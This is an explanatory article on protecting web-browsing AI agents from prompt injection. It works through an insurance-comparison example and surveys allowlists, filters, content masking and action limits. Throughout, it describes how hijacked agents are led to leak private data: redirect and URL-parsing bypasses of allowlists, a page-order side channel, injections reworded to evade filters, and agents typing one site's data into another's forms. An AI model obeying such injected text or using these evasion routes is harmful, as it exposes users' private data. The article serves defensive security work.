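Many injections in these tests are disguised commands, but the TRAP benchmark tests persuasion. Its planted messages used techniques known to work on people, such as appeals to authority, to draw agents away from their tasks. Across six leading models of 2025, the attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or the surrounding context often doubled the success rate.

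Newer models would probably do better, but any fixed set of scenarios warrants caution. If moving a message or rewording its context can double its effect, 129 scenarios cover only a small part of what an attacker could try. In the insurance task, a forum post that says "the insurer's own advisers always check the patient's letters first" may be harder to recognise as an attack than one that orders the assistant to ignore its instructions.

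Researchers also kept breaking real products. The four teams that Constantin counted in July 2026, one of which attacked Claude for Chrome, did so in the same month that Anthropic published its result of zero. Both results can be true, because a benchmark measures success rates only for the routes its designers thought of, and researchers can find others. A demonstration shows that at least one route into a particular product exists, but it gives no success rate, because researchers publish the attack that worked and not the many that failed.

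### Are better models enough?

On an optimistic reading, models will soon resist injections so well that nobody needs to restrict what they read. Injections succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5, compared with 81 against Opus 4.8, and with auto mode they succeeded in at most one scenario for each model. If this continues, a list of approved sites would cut the user off from much of the web to protect against an attack that almost never works.

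Auto mode checks the text the model reads and limits the actions it can take, so the zero in 129 is evidence for those safeguards combined with a resistant model. Without that combination, attackers still succeeded against every one of these models in at least two scenarios.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic was also cautious about its browser extension after testing it against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts the attacks' success rate at 1% and describes it as a meaningful risk. At that rate, a hostile page that reached 50,000 agents would hijack 500 sessions.

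The importance of a small success rate depends on how often agents encounter attacks. At the average rate found on the open web, a company running a million insurance comparisons a day would encounter injections in about a hundred of them. If 2.3% of those injections succeeded, which is the upper limit from the Opus 5 test, about two sessions a day would be compromised. Few of those would involve theft, which is rare among injections on the open web. For an assistant that only reads and summarises, this is a small risk, and it would be hard to justify blocking large parts of the web to remove it.

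If an attacker practices on the same product and then plants a post where insurance assistants are sure to find it, the estimate could rise from two sessions a day to hundreds until the company notices. Because the mailbox contains clinic letters, each of those sessions could cause irreversible harm.

A better model is less likely to obey a hostile post after opening it, while a restriction that excludes the forum makes the assistant less likely to open the post at all. Restrictions add less as models resist more reliably, so the case for them is strongest where the agent holds private data and can send it somewhere. These tests also count only harmful actions. If the forum post persuaded the assistant that a good plan never pays its claims, and the assistant recommended a worse one, the checking program would record a failed attack because no letters were stolen.

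## Does limiting an agent to approved sites make it safe?

A list of approved sites works even when an injection has succeeded, because the program around the model checks each address against the list before fetching anything, and no text on a web page can change the result. In the insurance task, an allowlist of the three insurers would block the complaints forum. It would also stop the assistant from leaking the clinic letters by opening an address on the attacker's server with their contents written into it. A list can block hostile text, but it is far better at keeping private data from leaking. It doesn't restrict email, so an assistant that has read a hostile instruction could still send the letters from the user's own mailbox.

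### Lists in current products

Developers who build on Claude or GPT models can give the search and fetch tools a list of allowed or blocked domains. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a request can include one list or the other but not both, and listing a domain also covers its subdomains. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains of either kind. In an example from its documentation, a model answering a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide may search only PubMed, the US register of clinical trials and the websites of three health agencies.

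Whether such a list works depends on small details. In Anthropic's search tool, an entry can name one part of a site, such as its blog, but in the fetch tool an entry like that never matches anything. If a developer blocks only the complaints section of a forum, the search tool won't return it, but the fetch tool can still open it. Anthropic previously documented these entries as supported in the fetch tool, so some developers may wrongly believe their blocklists cover such pages.

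A developer on OpenAI's forum reported a different problem in the thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*. Blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 searches. Another participant couldn't reproduce this, and the developer didn't see it again in a few later runs, so the report is weak evidence of a fault. But the tool can return every address it consulted, so it is easy to check that record against the blocklist.

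Coding agents usually start with much less access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of its Codex coding agent has no internet access by default after setup. A user who turns it on can choose an empty allowlist, a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, or the whole web. The user can also block the types of request that submit data to a site. GitHub gives its Copilot agent a similar firewall. A company that relies on such a list needs to know who can add to it. With Copilot, an organisation's list applies to all its projects, and each project can add more domains unless the owners turn that off. In Claude Science, Anthropic by default lets each member add domains to the list that governs code run on their own computer.

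Browser agents block some categories of site by default. Claude for Chrome can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial ones. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in these categories. Companies can add their own lists, and Anthropic advises them to start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it over time. Parker explains that Google's agent in Chrome needs the user's confirmation before it visits certain banking and medical sites. These rules mostly protect the user's accounts from a hijacked agent. They do little to protect the agent from hostile text, since a bank's own pages are unlikely to contain any.

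### How hostile text gets past a list

An allowlist covers whole sites, but an attacker needs only one post or advert on one of them. About a fifth of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from someone other than the site's operator. Google warns developers about user comments on otherwise trustworthy sites, and Parker adds customer reviews and frames, which are parts of a page that show content from another address, including many adverts. If the allowlist in the insurance task included a comparison site with customer reviews, the attacker could post there instead of on the forum.

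Codex's preset list has the same weakness. It includes GitHub, GitLab and the main public libraries of Python and JavaScript packages, all of which carry material from strangers. OpenAI's example of an injection is a bug report on GitHub containing an instruction for Codex to run a command that sends the project's latest change to an outside server. With the preset list on, Codex could still read the instruction, but the command would fail because the outside server isn't on the list.

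An attacker who expected this could instead have the agent post the data on GitHub, which is on the list and open to the public. Willison therefore praises allowlists only on the condition that nobody can use the listed domains to leak data. An insurer's price page probably meets that condition, but a site where anyone can publish doesn't. Blocking requests that submit data helps a good deal.

A list of approved sites does not stop an agent from reading an attacker's text if one of those sites is hacked. If an attacker takes control of an insurer's website and adds a hidden paragraph to the page for one plan, the agent still opens the page because its address is approved.

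A redirect can take an agent to an unapproved site even if nobody has hacked an approved one. A redirect is a server's reply that sends the visitor to another address, and many legitimate sites use them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can find an approved site that forwards visitors and write a link that passes through it to the attacker's page. A program that checks only the first domain finds it on the approved list and lets the request through. A program can prevent this by checking every address along the way.

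The check itself can also be faulty. Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent, lets developers set a list of allowed domains. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) reports that researchers at the security firm ARIMLABS.AI read Browser Use's code and found a way around the list, and it includes a working exploit. Web addresses have long allowed a username and password before the site's name, followed by an @ sign. An attacker can put an approved domain where the username goes and the hostile site after the @ sign, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) describes. Browser Use's check took the username for the destination and approved the address, while the browser correctly went to the hostile site. *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions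 before 0.1.45 as affected.

That bug was easy to fix, but other tricks exploit the same gap between what the check examines and where the connection goes. Anthropic warns about lookalike domains, in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one that looks the same. A lookalike of a blocked site isn't on the blocklist, and a careless administrator could paste one into an allowlist.

An attacker can also exploit the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. A domain's owner can change its address between the check and the connection, so that an apparently public site leads into a company's private network. Codex looks up each name first and blocks private destinations, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk without removing it. The attacker needs a domain that the list already allows, so this matters most for very broad lists.

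### Approving addresses instead of sites

OpenAI also objected that strict site lists produce frequent warnings, because people use far more of the web than its best-known sites. Users then learn to click through the warnings without thinking. In January 2026 the company described a rule for ChatGPT that approves exact addresses instead of whole sites.

The rule relies on a crawler, a program that records public web pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to open an address on its own, ChatGPT checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the page loads. Otherwise, ChatGPT has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

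Suppose the forum post tells the assistant to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with the diagnosis from the clinic letters. The assistant would have to compose that address during the conversation, so the crawler is very unlikely to have seen it, and ChatGPT wouldn't open it automatically. This protection works even if the attacker's site isn't on a blocklist. The assistant can still read the forum, because its threads are public. But an insurer's personalised quote page might trigger a warning, since its address may exist only for that user.

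OpenAI says the rule protects only against data leaking through the address itself. A page the rule allows may still contain false information or harmful instructions. The crawler can record the attacker's forum thread just as it records an insurer's price list, and the assistant can then open the thread and read the hidden paragraph.

Even as protection against leaks, the rule has a theoretical gap, because an agent can reveal information through which public addresses it opens and in what order. An attacker could publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the crawler to record them. A hijacked agent could then spell out a policy number in the attacker's server log by opening those pages in the right order. Each visit to one of N such pages can reveal up to log₂ N bits, about 5.2 for 36 pages. With a thousand pages, one for each diagnosis, a single visit would reveal the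 diagnosis, though not whose it was.

This would be slower and more conspicuous than putting the whole letter into one address. The attack would be easier under Anthropic's rule, which lets Claude open any address that appeared in an earlier search or fetch result. The attacker's first page could then list the addresses of the other 36, so the attacker wouldn't need to wait for a crawler. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests limiting the number of pages Claude may fetch. A limit of five would cut this leak to five characters.

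### Reading stored copies

An attacker can't learn anything from a server's log if the agent never contacts that server. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, relies on this. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. Browsing therefore sends no live requests outside the company's network, so the 36-page trick fails.

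This setting greatly limits what the assistant can do. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off agent mode and deep research (ChatGPT's tool for long investigations), and search results may be missing or out of date. In the insurance task, the assistant could still compare the plans, but perhaps with last year's premiums, and it couldn't fill in a quote form. For personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to connected services where that access conflicts with its protections, so the user might have to upload the clinic letters. A user who finds this too restrictive can turn the mode off for a single chat.

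Lockdown Mode restricts what leaves the system much more than what enters it. OpenAI says that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer. For example, the stored copy of the forum thread could include the hidden paragraph and lead the assistant to recommend the wrong plan. The setting also doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so a false note about the user's preferences could outlast the session. Company administrators can keep some connected apps on, and data can still leave through those.

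Developers can use the cached pages without the other measures. OpenAI's search tool has a cache-only setting, but an older version of the tool ignores it and searches the live web. Codex on a user's own computer searches the cache by default, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to injections. This claim is plausible for an attack aimed at one person, because the attacker can't write a page and have the agent read it a minute later, but the cache helps less against a page that has been online for a year.

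### Chrome's sets of sites

For each task, Chrome draws up two lists of sites, which Google calls "Agent Origin Sets". (An origin is roughly a single website as the browser identifies it.) One list is read-only, and the agent may also click and type on sites in the other.

The model that plans the task can propose a new origin but can't approve it. Before Chrome opens the site, a separate model checks whether it is relevant to the user's request. Chrome runs the same check if a page tries to send the browser to a new origin. The checking model receives no web content, so instructions in the forum post can't reach it directly. The planning model may also use pages the user chooses to share, but sharing a page doesn't let that model add other sites.

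If an agent has one set of sites it may only read and another where it may also act, data from the sites it reads can reach only the sites where it may act. Suppose the comparison site and the forum are read-only and one insurer's quote form is writable. A hijacked assistant could then type the user's details into the quote form but not into a form on the forum. Email and other tools need separate limits. Parker says Chrome also sorts tool calls into reading and writing and checks them.

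The check tests for relevance, and a relevant page can still be hostile. A forum about refused insurance claims is relevant to choosing a plan, so a sensible check would let the assistant read it, including the hidden paragraph. Isolating the checker also gives only partial protection, because the model that proposes the site may already have read hostile text. An attacker who registers a domain that sounds like an insurer's claims service might get it approved.

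Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, say it is unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant and how well that decision resists malicious input. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of breaches of Chrome's boundaries for agents, which gives outsiders a reason to test them.

### When one site's text reaches another site's data

Ordinary browsers already enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading or changing another site's content, even when both are open at once or one appears in a frame inside the other. That is why a person can keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious forum in the next.

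A browser's same-origin policy stops code from one site reading another site's data, but a browsing agent can undo this separation because it reads both sites into the same context. Suppose the user is logged in to an insurer's website, and an advert on the account page contains an injected instruction for any AI summarising the page to copy the summary into a form inside the advert. The advert's own code can't read the account details. But if the user asks for a summary and the agent follows the instruction, the agent reads the details and types them into the form, which then submits itself to the attacker. An allowlist that includes the insurer would not prevent this unless it also applied to frames, such as the one that loads the advert.

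Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven browsers for this weakness in January and February 2026. They built test websites on separate domains and tried each agent by hand. The table shows some of the results. It lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaves differently.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page instructs it to |
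|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
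| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The theft requires an agent that reads across sites, can type, and follows instructions on the page. Atlas in Agent Mode met all three conditions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner got it to carry data in both directions between an outer page and a frame. Gemini, Claude and Comet could also read across sites and type, but they refused the page's instructions, so only the model's resistance to injection protected one site's data from another site's text. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

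Google's design is supposed to hide frames from unrelated sites, but Gemini read such frames in this test, possibly because Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

These results are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. In the test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user's prompt told them to, and getting an agent to comply that way is easier than hijacking it with hidden text. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection attack. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals by Gemini, Claude and Comet are also weak evidence of safety. Their main finding is about the browsers' design. The same-origin policy used to hold whatever text a page contained, but in four of the seven browsers it now holds only as long as the model isn't fooled.

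An agent's memory can carry text between sites without any injection. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional user called Alice liked, it combined answers from pages they had visited earlier on different domains. A fake bank page with a false phone number could enter an agent's memory in the same way and resurface when the user later asks how to call the bank. Turning on an allowlist doesn't erase what a company's agents remember from earlier unrestricted browsing.

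### The case for blocking AI browsers altogether

In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers for now. It was concerned that agents could be hijacked and that these browsers can send the contents of open pages to the developer's servers. Limiting the browser to approved sites doesn't solve the second problem, because it can send the contents of harmless, approved pages too. A complete block deals with both problems, and nobody has to maintain a list or trust a domain check.

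Roesner and Kohlbrenner reached a similar conclusion in their paper, recommending that users avoid agentic browsers until their security improves. In a summary updated in April 2026, they gave milder advice, urging users to be cautious and singling out Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox more limited but more secure.

That difference is the best argument against a complete block. Firefox's assistant received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and it couldn't act on the page. A company that bans it along with Atlas's Agent Mode loses a useful tool to prevent a theft the tool couldn't have carried out. The ban would still make sense for a company that can't let page text leave its network. Gartner's advice also came before Lockdown Mode and before some models became much more resistant during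 2026.

A block is still reasonable for staff who are logged in to systems with medical or financial records, at least with the more powerful agents. The harm from one successful attack could outweigh years of convenience. A block is hard to justify for an employee who wants summaries of public news pages.

### Which tasks suit a list

Lists work best when the user knows which sites the task needs before it starts, and when strangers can't publish on those sites. Good examples are an agent that collects premiums from three insurers every month and one that enters invoices in a company's own accounting system. The semaglutide question in OpenAI's documentation also fits fairly well, because a handful of official sources can answer most of it. A coding agent that only installs packages needs few domains, but strangers can publish packages on them, so its list is useful mainly for stopping the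 agent from sending data elsewhere.

A list of approved sites suits open research poorly, because finding the right sites is part of the work. A user who asks whether an insurer pays its claims needs complaints, court cases and local news reports, and can't name the best sources in advance. A strict list would exclude much of this evidence. A list broad enough to include it would also let in forums, comment sections and little-known sites, where an attacker can easily leave a message for the agent.

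The insurance comparison involves both kinds of work, so the user could split it into two sessions. One could have only the clinic letters and access to the three insurers' sites. The other could search the open web for complaints without access to a mailbox or private files, so an attacker could not use a forum post to steal the letters.

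## Can a filter remove the dangerous parts of a page?

A list of approved sites can't admit the complaints forum without also admitting the attacker's post. With a filter, the assistant can open the forum, and software blocks, deletes or hides suspicious text before the model reads it. Filters catch most of the crude injections that researchers have collected from live websites. But hostile pages are so rare that nearly all of a filter's alarms are false, and attackers who can test their text against a filter usually find a version that gets through.

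### Three kinds of filter

Most filters are classifiers, which score a page and block it if the score passes a threshold. *BrowseSafe* (2025) describes one that Perplexity published for browser agents. The filter splits a long page into chunks, scores them in parallel, and blocks the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. The agent then receives a short notice instead of the page. The notice doesn't quote the attack, because the agent might obey the quotation, and the attacker might use the agent's report to improve the attack. In the insurance task, one suspicious post would stop the assistant from reading any of the thread.

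A stripping tool deletes only the suspicious passages. The simplest kind removes text that people can't see, which takes away very little that an honest user needs. But it misses most attacks in BrowseSafe++, the October 2026 collection by Chen and colleagues, because only about 8% of those injections sit in hidden text, code comments, metadata or similar places. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers moved any injection that didn't appear in a screenshot. To strip visible text, a tool has to detect the attack, so it makes the same mistakes as a classifier. It also has to find every piece of a command that an attacker has split across the page.

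A mask hides everything that outsiders wrote, hostile or not. The forum's menus and headings stay visible, and each post becomes a labelled blank.

Developers could also filter by topic, such as by blocking text that might shift a model's values, but the detectors below check only for instructions.

### Detection on realistic pages

Many earlier tests used one-line injections in short texts, which are easy to spot. *BrowseSafe* built 14,719 web pages from 100,000 anonymised results that a working browser agent had received, and put an injection in about half of them. Harmless lookalikes, such as ordinary code comments and hidden form fields, were added to pages both with and without injections. Averaged over more than 20 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed) fell from 90.2% on pages with no lookalikes to 81.2% on pages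 with three.

Perplexity's detector caught 84.1% of the attacks. The researchers set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless pages, though the published scores imply that it flagged about 1.7% of those in the test. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller open-source detector, caught about 22% of the attacks.

The attacks in that first set were synthetic. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues used 32,187 injections that an agent had encountered on live websites and 6,488 from the older set. They kept the injections word for word and rewrote the page around each one to protect privacy. Every attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except for the missing injection. Without these copies, a detector could score well by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

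The researchers also trained two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, and compared them with general-purpose models prompted to look for injections. The catch rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and error figures.

| Detector | Page format | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML markup | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
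| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML markup | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML markup | 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has an advantage on this test because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. But it is also far cheaper, at about $0.18 per thousand pages compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models, which matters because a filter has to check every page an agent opens.

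Page format affects which attacks a detector finds. When pages were in Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks, the catch rate fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that give the agent a new role, offer it a tool or override the user's preferences. It fell by about 4 points for direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. A developer who checks every page in several formats would catch more attacks. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when an alarm in any of three formats counted. However, each extra check can also raise a false alarm.

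Of the eleven attack types in the first *BrowseSafe* set, models did worst on injections in languages other than English, averaging 76% balanced accuracy, compared with 85% for the easiest type. BrowseSafe++ doesn't give detection rates by language, but about 89% of its injections are at least partly in English, so a detector trained on it gets relatively few examples in any other language.

Attackers also change their methods. Chen and colleagues sorted the live injections by type, goal and place on the page, and counted 481 combinations by the end of 2025. By late September 2026 there were 614. An experiment with the first *BrowseSafe* detector suggests that attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page are harder to catch than unfamiliar types of attack. The researchers retrained the detector without some categories, then tested it on them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught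 with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.905 normally, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page. It handled unfamiliar websites well.

### Ten thousand alarms for seven attacks

About half the pages in each collection are hostile. On the open web, only about 8 pages in a million carry an injection, so a filter's alarm is much more likely to be false there.

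Suppose a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages containing 8 injections, it would catch about 7 and also flag about 10,000 harmless pages, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged pages would contain an injection.

In general, if a share p of pages carry an injection, and the filter catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

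d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is tiny, raising the catch rate hardly helps. A perfect catch rate would add only one more real alarm, and the 10,000 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0007%.

A false alarm does less harm if the agent can use another page, but the harm adds up. If an insurance comparison takes a dozen pages, and each harmless page independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about one comparison in nine loses at least one page. At BrowseSafe-Guard's 7% rate on Markdown, more than half do. The clean twins in BrowseSafe++ all come from pages that once carried an injection, and they often include harmless instructions, so ordinary pages may set off fewer false alarms.

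Data from live use also show mostly false alarms. Chen and colleagues found a real injection in only 5.3% of the pages that automatic checks had marked. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if these included all the real injections, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

More of the filter's alarms are real when an attacker has targeted the agent. Suppose the hostile forum thread turns up in every insurance comparison, so that one page in twelve is hostile. In a million pages, the same filter now catches the thread 75,000 times and misses it 8,333 times. It also raises about 9,200 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms are real. If about one page in 90 were hostile, half the alarms would be real. A company could notice 75,000 alarms about one thread and block that thread.

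This assumes the filter still catches 90%. An attacker who has gone to the trouble of targeting insurance assistants will probably also test the post against the filter. If rewording the post cuts the catch rate to 20%, the attack gets through about 67,000 times.

### Attackers who test the filter first

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including four filters, with methods adapted to each. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The researchers used automated searches that revised an attack after each failure, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

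Newer filters have also done poorly against attackers who adapt. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and gave the agent 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker started from a real injection and rewrote it up to 63 times, using the agent's behaviour as feedback.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
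| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completes the task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the original injections and nearly doubled the average number of attempts an attacker needed, but that is little protection against someone who can try 64 times. The filter also helps only on hostile pages, while the drawback in the last row affects every user.

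Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested attacks with no suspicious wording. Their pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again because the session has expired. The harm comes from where the button leads, which a screenshot doesn't show. Several defences had almost completely stopped an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly, but three detectors never raised an alarm on the new ones. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, did much better at first, limiting the attack to 16% of runs with one type of agent. That rate rose to 81% after the attacker had up to ten rounds to adapt.

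The agent in these tests was a small open model that fell for about 90% of the pop-ups with no defence, so a stronger model might well be fooled less often. A more informative result came when the researchers retrained WARD, another detector, on their fixed attack pages. Attacks on those pages stopped working entirely, but WARD then flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with one type of agent and 77% with the other, up from about 1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers don't report testing the retrained version against an attacker who adapts to it.

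### Is spotting an attack like spotting a lie?

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that filters fail against mature attacks because these attacks resemble the way con artists deceive people. To recognise such an attack, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context it needs.

The company's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to last Thursday's meeting about a restructuring. Among routine requests, it includes one to review an employee's details and a claim that the assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. To identify the email as false, a filter would need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the recipient's employer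 has such a system.

A filter could flag any outside text that asks an AI assistant to send personal details somewhere, without deciding whether the story behind the request is true. It would sometimes block a real request. That would be acceptable in the insurance task, since an honest forum post has no reason to mention the reader's mailbox. It would be a bigger problem in an office, where colleagues may send one another's assistants real instructions all day. The filter also wouldn't stop the sign-in pop-up, whose text could be identical to a real notice, so the useful check there is where the button leads.

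The measurements partly support OpenAI. In the first *BrowseSafe* set, models had an average balanced accuracy of 84.9% on openly worded attacks and 74.6% on those written to blend in with the page. The lower figure is still well above the 50% that guessing would give. Blended attacks seem rare so far, since about 96% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are openly worded. However, Chen and colleagues found most of those injections with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so their collection would miss the attacks that OpenAI has in mind.

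### What a filter adds to other safeguards

OpenAI concludes that developers can't rely on filtering alone, which leaves room for filters as one layer of defense among several. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Most injections on the open web are of this kind.

The best evidence for combining safeguards still comes from Anthropic's tests, in which probes and auto mode greatly reduced successful attacks on models the company had also trained to resist injections.

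A separate filter can help even when it is no better than the agent at detecting attacks. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models twice on the same pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to finish. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, even partially, it had flagged that page as an attack in the detection test. So a model may follow an injection during a task even though it would detect the attack if checking the page were its only job.

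Combined safeguards may protect less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. BrowseSafe-Guard let through 5.5% of the original injections, and 4.0% succeeded against the unprotected agent. If the two had failed independently, only about 0.2% of the attacks would have succeeded, but 1.4% did. One likely reason is that an injection worded well enough to fool the agent is also more likely to fool the filter. Another is that some attackers only want to stop the agent from finishing its task, and a filter can do that by blocking the page.

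### Hiding everything that strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that doesn't need to recognise attacks. The method, UCM, depends on labels in a page's underlying structure that separate the site owner's content from outside content, such as reviews, comments and adverts. It replaces each piece of outside content with a numbered placeholder before the agent sees the page.

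When the agent needs something from behind a placeholder, it sends a question to a second model that can read the text but can't act. The agent must also specify the form of the answer, which can be yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list of up to ten options. The program rejects anything else. In the insurance task, the assistant could ask whether each forum post describes a refused claim, and count the answers. The hidden paragraph could change the answer for its own post from no to yes, but it couldn't send the agent an instruction to search the mailbox, because none of the permitted answers can contain one.

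The researchers tested this on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, with a strengthened set of planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% when the agent had a written warning, and never with UCM. On ten websites the researchers built, agents completed as many tasks as before, but the cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. Some tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to read.

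Tasks that need a stranger's actual words don't fit this scheme. On GitLab, four of the 41 kinds of task required names, email addresses or file contents from hidden text, and the agent could finish them only if the user read and approved each extract. Someone who wants to know why an insurer refuses claims would face the same problem, because most of the useful information on a complaints forum is in the posts.

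UCM also doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks about each project in turn and acts on the first yes. An attacker who can get a false yes for another project can redirect the invitation there. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested UCM in the worst case, where the attacker dictates the output of any model that has read hostile text. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. They also point out that UCM doesn't stop private data from leaking.

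The protection depends on accurate labels. When the researchers wrongly marked one attacked element as trustworthy, 6% of attacks succeeded. Few sites have these labels today, so Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer them from the page's structure. They removed all the text first, which kept attackers from influencing the result. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

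Finally, UCM treats whatever the site's owner wrote as safe. It would hide the attacker's forum post, but not the injections that site operators place themselves, which are the most common kind on the open web. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using UCM on a list of trusted domains, with ordinary detectors for unknown pages. An assistant that opened an obscure comparison site would still depend on a detector.

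## Is it better to restrict what an agent can do after reading?

Lists and filters try to keep the attacker's post away from the insurance assistant. The main alternative is to assume that some hostile page will fool the assistant, and limit the harm it can then do. The assistant may read the whole complaints forum, including the hidden paragraph, as long as it can't send the clinic letters to the attacker.

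OpenAI, which doubts that filters can catch a well-made lie, compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so separate software caps how much the worker can refund. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to focus on limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. He suggests asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker with access to the insurance user's mailbox could steal clinic letters and also use the password reset emails that arrive there to get into other accounts.

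His employer, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has since repeated this advice for agents in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access. According to the magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre had earlier advised organisations to give an agent the minimum access it needs for the shortest possible time. In the insurance task, that could mean connecting one folder of letters for an afternoon instead of the whole mailbox permanently.

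### Private data, hostile text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The insurance assistant has all three because it can read the private letters, read the forum and send email. Access to the mailbox alone would be enough, because anyone can email the user instructions for the assistant.

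Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but it is hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. It can leak data by loading an image from the attacker's server or by showing the user a link that contains the data. Willison notes that companies usually fix such leaks in their own products, but they can't protect a user who connects tools from several makers.

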